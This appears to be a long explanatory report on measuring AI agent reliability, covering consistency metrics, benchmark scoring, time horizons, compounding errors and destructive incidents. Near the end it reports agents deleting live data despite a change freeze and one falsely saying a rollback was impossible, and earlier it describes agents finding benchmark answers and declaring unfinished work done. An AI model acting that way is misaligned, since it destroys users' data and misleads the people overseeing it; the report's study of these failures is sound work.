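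These scores don't measure how often models fail on everyday requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed. Misread pictures also caused 73 per cent of the wrong answers. The results on families without pictures are more relevant to agents that read API results and terminal output, and there the top nine models scored 83 to 97 per cent on the strictest measure. The scoring also counted refusals, cut-off answers and technical errors as failures. If these had counted as correct, Claude Fable 5.2 would have scored 76.9 per cent instead of 73.7.

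Individual human testers answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly, a lower one-try score than every model in the table except the last. They answered each question only once and never saw the variants, so nobody knows how they would have done on the strictest measure.

More reasoning improved consistency for some models. Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the strictest measure rose from 63.1 per cent at low reasoning effort to 80.5 at high. On mathematical and rule-following questions, the score rose from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent. Gemini 4 Neon did about equally well at either setting.

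### Four dimensions of reliability

Repeated runs show how often an agent fails, but a user may also want to know how it copes with a change in wording, whether it can tell when it has failed and how much damage it does. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide reliability into four dimensions, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

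- Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it keeps working when tools fail, data formats change or the user rewords the request.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety, in their narrow sense, is how often it breaks a rule and how serious the consequences are.

The paper measures these with twelve metrics. The table lists the most useful ones for deciding whether to delegate. All run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

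| Metric | Formula | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | The average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded | 1 if a task always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time |
| Prompt robustness | Accuracy with reworded requests ÷ accuracy with the original ones, up to 1 | 0.8 means that rewording costs the agent a fifth of its successes |
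| Fault robustness | Accuracy with injected tool faults ÷ normal accuracy, up to 1 | 1 means that the faults did no harm |
| Discrimination | The share of pairs, each with one success and one failure, in which the agent was more confident about the success | 0.5 is no better than chance |
| Brier score | 1 − the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure | An agent that is 90 per cent sure and fails loses 0.81 on that task |
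| Safety | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations) | 1 means no violations, or harmless ones |

The first metric distinguishes the two invented agents. The steady agent scores 1. The erratic agent has a success rate of 0.8 on every task, so it scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time could cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent, and an average would hide that risk.

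The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The other tasks were 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of the tau2-bench customer-service test, in which agents change bookings and issue refunds. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the requests, changed data formats and injected tool faults with a probability of 20 per cent. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

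The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its words where they could. Runs still differed, because the order of calculations on a busy server can change tiny rounding errors, and one different word early on can lead an agent to take different actions.

The final version of the study finds that accuracy rose substantially over 24 months while overall reliability rose only a little. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, reliability improved modestly on τ-bench, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. The table compares two OpenAI models on τ-bench, using figures from the dashboard's pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

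| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Robustness | 0.922 | 0.973 |
| Discrimination | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Predictability (Brier score) | 0.695 | 0.844 |
| Safety | 0.968 | 0.962 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled injected faults such as timeouts and error responses well, which fits the evidence that agents usually notice an explicit error. Many had more trouble when a request was reworded.

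Wrong charges and refunds were the most common safety violation on τ-bench. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4 per cent of tasks, or about one in 16, with an average severity of 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. Its safety score is therefore 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or 0.96. A score so close to 1 can make violations seem rarer than they were.

### Did reliability really lag behind accuracy?

The finding depends partly on how the metrics work. An agent that fails every time gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. In Princeton's *Benchmark*, the dashboard's GAIA page, the agent with the lowest accuracy, 12.9 per cent, scored 0.84 for outcome consistency. The three agents with the highest overall reliability also scored 0.84, with accuracies between 68.5 and 79.2 per cent. The researchers intended this, since a user can plan around an agent that always fails the same tasks. But the score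 is only useful alongside accuracy, whereas pass^k counts only successes.

Using only five runs per task also makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a true 80 per cent chance of success on every task will sometimes succeed in all five runs by luck and get a perfect score for that task. Its expected score is about 0.49, although the formula would give 0.36 if the true rate were known. An earlier version of the metric made agents look less consistent than they are, because it gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported outcome consistency of 30 to 75 per cent using that version in *New Paper*, their post about the first draft. With the corrected formula, the dashboard's combined scores run from 0.55 to 0.87.

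Predictability also depends partly on accuracy, although the study presents its metrics as independent of it. An agent that always reported 90 per cent confidence would have a Brier score of 0.67 with GPT-5.2's accuracy and 0.83 with GPT-5.5's. Those numbers are close to the real scores, so much of the apparent gain in predictability could have come from being right more often. This effect can't explain the improvement in discrimination, because an agent that always reports the same confidence gets no credit on that measure.

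The two trends are also measured on different scales. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the failure rate on τ-bench fell by 48 per cent, from 39.7 to 20.5 per cent of attempts. The gap between overall reliability and a perfect score shrank by about 40 per cent, so by this measure reliability lagged only slightly. The gap for outcome consistency, however, shrank by only about 17 per cent. This is one pair of models on 26 tasks, but it suggests that the paper's claim is more convincing for consistency than for overall reliability.

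Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that reliability stops mattering once accuracy is high enough. They say this is true only near perfect accuracy, and their post puts the threshold for unsupervised, high-stakes work at 99.9 to 99.999 per cent. A shop that issues 1,000 refunds a month would get ten wrong at 99 per cent accuracy and one wrong at 99.9 per cent. They acknowledge that agents would become fully reliable in about three years if the current trend continued in a straight line. They don't expect it to, because they think going from 99 to 99.9 per cent will be as hard as going from 90 to 99, though they have no data on this yet.

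Consistency isn't always desirable. Someone who uses an agent to brainstorm wants different answers each time, and an agent that varies its steps may find a way around an obstacle. The researchers suggest that users leave out any metric that doesn't suit their purpose.

The study used one wrapper per benchmark and a language model to judge safety. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, cautions that agents' rankings can change with the choice of tasks, their difficulty and the judge. It also argues that systems that act on the outside world need a test of recoverability, meaning how well they return to a sound state after a failure. The Princeton dashboard doesn't cover Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so it can't show whether the latest models have closed the gap.

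### How benchmarks score the end state

All of these figures depend on deciding correctly whether a run succeeded. For API work, τ-bench compares the database after the conversation with the database that a correct solution would have produced. For command-line work, Terminal-Bench gives the agent an isolated Linux system and then runs tests on what the agent leaves there. GAIA's tasks are questions, so it compares the final answer with a stored one and doesn't check whether the agent changed anything while working.

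The reference solution may be wrong. Other researchers found that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench had errors, such as an incorrect expected outcome or an ambiguous request, and Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Without the faulty tasks, accuracy rose for all of the agents, and predictability improved more than the other dimensions. An agent that does a task correctly and says so with confidence looks overconfident if the reference solution is wrong. Removing the faulty tasks had no reliable effect on consistency, which makes sense because an agent can fail an impossible task the same way every time.

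Such errors are common even in simple material. Kelly and colleagues removed the questions that people found hard, then checked the remaining 251 families and dropped 115 because of ambiguity, wrong reference answers, unreliable grading or variants that changed the task.

Tests can also check too little or too much. Bechard's and Jacobs's teams found that a test checking only for the requested change will pass an agent that makes the change but also deletes something else. Comparing the entire database avoids this problem, but it may fail an agent for a harmless difference, such as the wording of a note on a customer's account. When the agent should refuse a request, such as a refund the customer isn't entitled to, the database should stay the same, so an agent that crashes before doing anything also passes.

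An agent may also find the answers. When the Princeton team audited its GAIA setup, it found three ways for this to happen:

- The folder that held each task's input also held a file with the correct answer.
- The paths of attached files included the name of the benchmark, which told the agent that it was taking a test.
- Some agents went straight to websites that host copies of the answers.

The team removed the answers and the benchmark's name and blocked common sites that hosted copies. The same audit uncovered faults that had made agents look worse than they were. A missing software component had caused every task with an Excel spreadsheet to fail, and agents could open files in restricted folders but had no equivalent way to write files there. An agent that failed those tasks in all five runs would have looked perfectly consistent, even though the wrapper caused the failures.

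Small benchmarks add uncertainty. With 26 tasks, each task accounts for 3.8 percentage points of accuracy, so the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 is about five tasks.

### Success rates for different kinds of work

Evidence from real work shows how much a single average can conceal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's own coding agents perform on AI research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often they finished without human help:

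| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | – | 79% |
| Writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users | – | 25% |

Success rates doubled in seven months for tasks of two to four hours and nearly tripled for longer tasks. But a manager who relied on the 46 per cent figure would probably delegate too little of the monitoring work and too much of the serving code.

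A task can also succeed without being fully delegated. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes an earlier OpenAI finding, from September. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had needed at least one human intervention. Someone had to be available to notice when the agent was stuck or going wrong, and a plain success rate doesn't count that person's time.

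The figures come from work that OpenAI's researchers chose to give to agents. The rise since March understates the agents' progress if the researchers chose harder tasks as agents improved, and overstates it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly. The estimates also can't show how consistent the agents were. A 79 per cent success rate at monitoring could mean that agents always miss certain kinds of problem or that they miss about a fifth of all problems at random. Distinguishing the two would require running the same task repeatedly, which people rarely do.

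A user can do this on a small scale with old work. The shopkeeper could take 20 past orders with known outcomes, including some awkward ones, and run each five times on a copy of the shop's records. Orders that fail every time should go to a person. Mixed results on an order suggest that the agent needs checking even on cases it can solve. If all 100 runs succeed, the result is encouraging but not conclusive. As with the repeated prompt-injection tests, runs of the same order aren't independent, so the evidence is closer to 20 successes than to 100. At 95 per cent confidence, the agent could still fail on as many as 14 per cent of similar orders.

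## How errors add up over many steps

A long task succeeds only if every step does. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing n steps is p^n. This is the same formula as pass^k, the chance that k repeated runs all succeed.

To find the length at which the success rate falls to s, set p^n equal to s and take logarithms:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

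At 99 per cent accuracy per step, a 20-step task succeeds 82 per cent of the time, and a 69-step task succeeds about half the time.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 20 steps | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 2 | 7 |
| 99% | 82% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets an agent complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Improving accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent would hardly change the score on a test of single steps, but it raises the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time from 69 steps to 693.

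The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, that an error doesn't affect the chance of another, and that any error ruins the task. Recovery relaxes the last assumption. If the agent catches and repairs a share r of its errors, its effective accuracy per step is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − r).

If each step has a 99 per cent chance of being right (p) and 90 per cent of errors are later corrected (r), only about one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error. The task length at which the agent succeeds half the time then rises to about 690 steps.

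That calculation treats all errors as equally easy to catch, but agents notice explicit errors far more often than plausible wrong values. Suppose half of an agent's errors produce a visible message, and the agent repairs 90 per cent of those and none of the others. Then r is 45 per cent, and the half-success length is 126 steps. Repairing every visible error would raise that length only to 138 steps. Some errors can't be repaired, such as a refund that the wrong customer has already spent.

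Whether one error ruins the whole task depends on how the steps are connected. If an agent handles 240 separate orders with 99 per cent accuracy, it has only a 9 per cent chance of getting them all right, but on average it gets just 2.4 orders wrong, and the rest are unaffected. When an agent moves a database to a new system, each step builds on the one before, so a single mistake can spoil everything after it.

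### Accuracy during a run

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested these assumptions with a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. Each model had a dictionary in which every five-letter word stood for a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

Without written reasoning, all but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones that did equally well on the first turn, which fits the formula's prediction that tiny differences in accuracy matter over a long task.

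The researchers also found that accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on, which the formula doesn't predict. They scored each turn by whether the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. An old mistake therefore wasn't counted again, so the fall in accuracy means the models were making new mistakes more often.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up ones, varying the share of errors, and measured accuracy on turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning. A model is trained to continue text plausibly, and another mistake is a plausible continuation of a history full of mistakes.

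Very large models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect on turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. For these models, one error makes the next more likely, so errors aren't independent.

Written reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Other remedies were less successful. Asking a model to recheck its total on every turn used up space in the prompt, and the reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, because the latest running total contains everything the model needs. But an agent that drops its early history may lose the user's instructions.

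Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in a single reply. With at least 80 per cent accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six when it had to answer directly. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps. These figures don't indicate how many calls an agent can make safely, because the models are from 2025 and adding numbers is much simpler than most work with tools.

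The researchers also looked for self-conditioning in realistic tasks by reading records of failed runs that another team had annotated. They estimate that a similar pattern occurred in about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA, 33 per cent on a simulated shopping site and 48 per cent in a simulated household. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's, since an agent may repeat a failed action for other reasons, such as failing to generate an alternative.

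### Measuring length in human time

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. People with relevant experience attempt each one, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It also runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent success rate.

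An agent's two-hour horizon refers to how long the work takes a person, and the agent usually finishes several times faster. The people timed were new to the project, so an employee who knows the company's code might need much less time for the same job.

METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because different people could work on them in parallel. Processing 240 refunds is likewise a short task repeated many times. Repairing a faulty payment system could be a long task, because each fix may reveal another problem.

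METR (2026) estimated in January that horizons had doubled about every 196 days over the whole period it measured. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the test had few tasks the model couldn't do. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't establish an upper limit.

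Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new test includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were weaker at work that required judgement than at coding. For instance, when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

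The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. But a consistent error in those times, as large as the usual difference between people, would multiply or divide a model's horizon by 2.3.

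Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. METR (2026) reports that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require reading a computer screen than for software tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-based estimates with data from companies' own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than that inside Google. These ratios are rough because Naam extrapolated the METR figures from a general index of model ability.

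Even within METR's own tasks, the same increase in human time doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

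### Constant or falling risk

An agent's hazard is its chance of failing at the next step, given that it hasn't failed yet. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a roughly constant hazard for each minute of human time, which gives the p^n formula with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25 per cent chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's. Its 50 per cent horizon would be a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance.

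Ord showed that this model, which has one adjustable number, fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, which has two. Ord's model predicts an 80 per cent horizon about a third as long as the 50 per cent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes and a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes. That ratio is about a quarter, and its difference from the prediction was within the margin of error.

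Later work pointed to a falling hazard. According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, an analysis by Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to the data. These have the form

S(t) = exp(−(t/c)^k),

where S(t) is the success rate on tasks of length t, c sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is lower and rises if k is higher. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord then also concluded that hazards probably decline during a task.

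The choice of curve matters a great deal to a user who needs high reliability. The table shows what two curves predict for an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours.

| Required success rate | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, Weibull with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 52 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 49 minutes | 31 minutes |
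| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

A falling hazard concentrates the risk at the beginning, so very short tasks fail more often than they would under a constant hazard. The bottom row is an extrapolation under either formula. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

### How easy and hard tasks imitate a falling hazard

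The curves can't establish that any agent's hazard falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. In a hypothetical set of 200 tasks, the agent has a constant 10 per cent chance of failing in each hour of work on the 100 easy tasks, and a constant 50 per cent chance on the 100 hard ones.

| Hour | Easy jobs at the start | Hard jobs at the start | Jobs that fail during the hour | Failure rate |
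|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 30% |
| 2 | 90 | 50 | 34 | 24% |
| 3 | 81 | 25 | 21 | 19% |
| 4 | 73 | 13 | 14 | 16% |

The overall failure rate falls by almost half, even though no job has become safer, because the hard jobs fail early and mostly easy ones remain. Each of METR's tasks has a single length, so its data compare different tasks instead of following one group over time, but the same effect appears. In this example, one-hour tasks succeed 70 per cent of the time and four-hour tasks 36 per cent, whereas a constant failure rate of 30 per cent an hour would give only 24 per cent for the four-hour tasks.

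Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao worked out its consequences. If the 80 per cent horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon on METR's usual curve, the curve could come entirely from tasks with constant hazards, but it could also come from tasks whose hazards rise. More data of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right, because they all produce exactly the same curve.

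METR's tasks do vary in this way. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The success rate at each task length is enough to decide how long a task to delegate, but deciding when to supervise also requires knowing what causes those rates. If the risk of failure really fell during each task, a person could watch the beginning closely and relax later. In the example, however, a hard job is just as likely to fail in its fourth hour as in its first.

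Repeated runs can help separate the explanations. In the example, 53 per cent of two-hour tasks succeed. If all those tasks were equally hard, two runs of the same task would both succeed 28 per cent of the time (0.53 × 0.53). With the mixture, the figure is 36 per cent, because an easy task tends to succeed both times.

Zhao applied this idea to METR's published runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard. Comparisons of runs made at different times instead suggested a rising hazard for all five leading models in the older data and for three of the five models that allowed the comparison in the newer data. But an analysis limited to newer tasks with measured rather than estimated human times gave no clear sign of a rise for any of ten leading models.

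These results also assume that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, which can't be tested with METR's data. If long tasks are harder from the start, success rates will drop steeply with length even if the hazard never rises during a task.

### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao tested that assumption in four experiments, with the main tests fixed in advance. Each task was a chain of simple arithmetic. The model received a starting number and two lists of numbers. At each step, it multiplied the previous result by a number from one list and added a number from the other. Each 24-step task was exactly the first half of a 48-step task, so any difference in accuracy on those 24 steps had to come from something about the longer version.

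Each experiment used 100 new chains and ran each chain eight times at each length. Both models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, could reason before answering. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended at step 24, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48.

| Experiment | Model | Lengths compared | Drop in accuracy on the shared steps (percentage points) | 95% interval |
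|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 | 10.7 to 20.1 |
| Replication, same settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 | 9.8 to 18.4 |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 | 8.3 to 17.6 |
| Search for causes | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 | 5.1 to 14.1 |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 | 26.0 to 36.7 |

The third experiment was meant to separate the effect of longer lists in the prompt from the effect of asking for more steps. Longer lists lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 11.5 points, even though they added only 144 tokens. Asking for more steps made little difference. With gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for 16.9 points and the request for more steps for about 11.4, though that comparison also involved a small change in the instructions. In 69 of its 800 longer runs, gpt-oss-20b gave no readable answer. Counting all of those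 as correct would still leave a drop of at least 22.8 points.

With the recommended settings, most of Qwen3-8B's extra errors came near the end of the steps the two task lengths shared. Its failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8 per cent when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4 per cent when the task continued to step 48. Reasoning therefore didn't prevent these errors, although it removed self-conditioning in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues. The two findings are compatible, because a longer list can cause errors before the model has made any mistakes to imitate.

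When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value for step 24, its failure rate fell back to that of a short task. This suggests that dividing a long job into parts can help, but only if a person or program checks the value passed from one part to the next, because a wrong starting value would make the whole next part wrong.

The evidence comes from two fairly small models doing one kind of arithmetic without tools. It shows that the assumption can fail, but we don't know whether it fails in METR's tasks. Giving an agent 24 orders at a time instead of 240 would still be an easy precaution, since separate orders don't need to share a prompt.

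### How an early mistake spreads

An agent's later steps can make an early mistake worse even if each is correct in itself. Suppose the shopkeeper asks the agent to refund October orders that were late, except those from wholesale customers, then email each customer and close any complaint about the delay.

| Mistake | What happens next | Why it is hard to notice |
|---|---|---|
| The agent picks the wrong one of two customers named Maria Lopez | It uses that customer's identifier to issue store credit, send the email and close a complaint | The records agree with one another, but they concern the wrong person |
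| It treats the first 100 of 240 orders as the full list | It calculates a total and marks October as finished | The total is correct for those 100 orders, and the next run skips October |
| It forgets the exception for wholesale customers after 60 orders | It refunds wholesale orders from then on | A spot check of the early orders finds nothing wrong |
| It stops before closing the complaints | Nothing | Every call in the log succeeded |

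In the p^n formula, the first three count as one or a few errors, but the damage depends on when they occur and how many later calls rely on them. A wrong identifier in the second of 20 calls can affect the 18 calls after it, while the same mistake in the last call affects only that call.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied such failures in more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4. The agents browsed websites, ran operating-system commands, queried databases and controlled a simulated robot. The researchers lengthened the tasks by adding necessary steps or combining several tasks into one.

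Several of their examples match the table closely:

- An agent building a database report left out the filter that excluded deleted records from an early table. Every later calculation used that table, so all of the results were too high.
- A shell command failed without an error message, and the agent carried on with commands that depended on it.
- A shopping agent set a filter for new products, as instructed, but after many more pages added a "Renewed" item to the cart.
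- A user told an agent never to touch the payments part of a database. In a later clean-up, the agent proposed deleting an index there.

In the last two cases, the instruction was still in the prompt, but the agent no longer followed it. Wang and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting and distinguish it from memory limitation, in which the wrapper has removed or shortened the earlier text. Allowing a longer prompt could prevent memory limitation, but it wouldn't necessarily help an agent that overlooks an instruction still in the prompt. Repeating the instruction just before the relevant action might help in that case.

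Success rates in web, operating-system and database tasks generally held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came after very few added subtasks in web tasks, and robot tasks declined steeply from the start. Under the simple formula, 90 per cent success per subtask would give overall rates of 90, 81, 73 and 66 per cent for one to four subtasks, with the largest drop at the beginning. A later drop suggests that accuracy falls as tasks get longer, as in the experiments by Sinha's team and Zhao, or that the added subtasks were harder than the original ones. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

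A language model classified the failures. About 72.5 per cent fell into a group that covered planning mistakes, misunderstood instructions, problems with the environment and the build-up of earlier errors. The other 27.5 per cent involved memory limits, forgotten constraints or false assumptions. The model agreed well with a human reader, but the comparison covered only 40 runs, and one failure can fit several categories. Wang and colleagues argue that planning mistakes are especially harmful because they often come early and affect everything that follows. They recommend checking and repairing the plan during the run, but they didn't test whether this would help.

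Researchers who study long tasks often complain that agents omit the last steps. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists declaring a half-finished job done as a typical failure, along with losing track of an earlier decision and drifting from the goal. It also reports that the wrapper often limits how long a task an agent can complete, and that the same model can manage longer tasks with a better wrapper. For example, a wrapper could keep a list of unfinished items outside the prompt and show it to the agent before accepting a final message.

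Newer models make fewer mistakes on long tasks, but the mistakes that remain can be harder to notice. Claude Mythos 5 solved some METR tasks that no public model had solved before. It still occasionally misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks, and it chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. An agent that chooses a poor measure early can carry out every later step correctly and still produce the wrong result.

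## Actions that damage data or exceed the request

Most of the errors described so far leave a wrong figure or an unfinished job that somebody can usually correct. Deleting or overwriting data is worse, because there may be no correct version left. Agents do this without any attacker involved, and often without being asked to delete anything. The table illustrates five causes, using the shopkeeper's agent as the example.

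| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong target | The agent empties what it takes for the test shop's database, but its connection leads to the live one |
| A path or link that leads elsewhere | It empties a temporary folder that contains a link to the shop's invoices, and deletes the invoices |
| Credentials broader than the task | Its password for reading orders also allows it to delete them |
| A vague goal | The shopkeeper says "tidy up the old orders", meaning archive them, and the agent deletes them |
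| A destructive shortcut | An import fails because some customers already have records, so the agent deletes those records and tries again |

A password with broad permissions lets an agent carry out a bad decision that the service would otherwise have blocked, though it doesn't cause the agent to decide to delete anything. Several of the incidents below combine such a password with another cause, and removing either might have prevented the loss.

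### Mistaking live data for a test copy

Developers normally keep at least two copies of a system. Production is the live copy that customers use, while development and staging copies are for trying out changes. A command that is routine on a test copy can be disastrous in production, and an address in a settings file may be all that determines which copy the command affects.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app by describing it to the agent of Replit, an online programming service. According to SaaStr, Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and given eleven warnings in capital letters. When some database queries then returned no results, the agent ran destructive commands that removed 1,206 records about executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains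 that Replit used a single database for preview, testing and production at the time. Lemkin had assumed that the preview version had its own.

The agent also falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature covering database changes. Lemkin recovered the data, but SaaStr says the false claim nearly stopped him.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", so the company doesn't dispute that it happened. The account of what led up to it comes from Lemkin, who didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, as The Stack notes. The agent itself said it "panicked" over the empty results. Fortune (2025) also reports that, when Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted to acting without authorisation. Such confessions are weak evidence about causes, because a model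 asked to explain an action writes a plausible account based on the text in its prompt. It can be wrong about its reasons, just as this agent was wrong about the rollback.

A confusion between environments also destroyed a database in July 2026, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. Claude Opus 5 mistook production for a test environment while working with Prisma, a tool that can change a database's structure to match a program's code. Backups restored only part of the data, and Antipov draws a lesson about the risk of unlimited rights. The source is a news report rather than a statement by the developer, and the exact request and command are not established.

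Database migration tools make it easy for an agent to delete live data by mistake. Many have a command that programmers routinely use to empty and rebuild a development database. The command typically reads the database's address from a settings file. If that file contains the live database's address, an agent can write the correct command for resetting a development database and still delete customers' data.

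Agents can also delete the wrong folder. In August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook a developer's home directory, which holds a user's personal files, for a temporary backup and deleted it while trying to undo an error. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes another case that month, which involved a "variable collision". This usually means that two parts of a script use the same name for different values, so a deletion command can receive the wrong folder.

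### Links that lead out of the folder

An agent can also choose the right folder and still delete files elsewhere. A Windows junction is a link that looks like a folder but points to another location. In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had followed 614 junctions out of a test folder and deleted 48,218 working files.

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) gives the fullest account of the incident. The developer, who was repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data, told the agent to copy the necessary files, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last one required the agent to rebuild a test environment called the "mirror", in which the junctions pointed to the live files. While cleaning up the mirror, the agent deleted about 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 should have been deleted.

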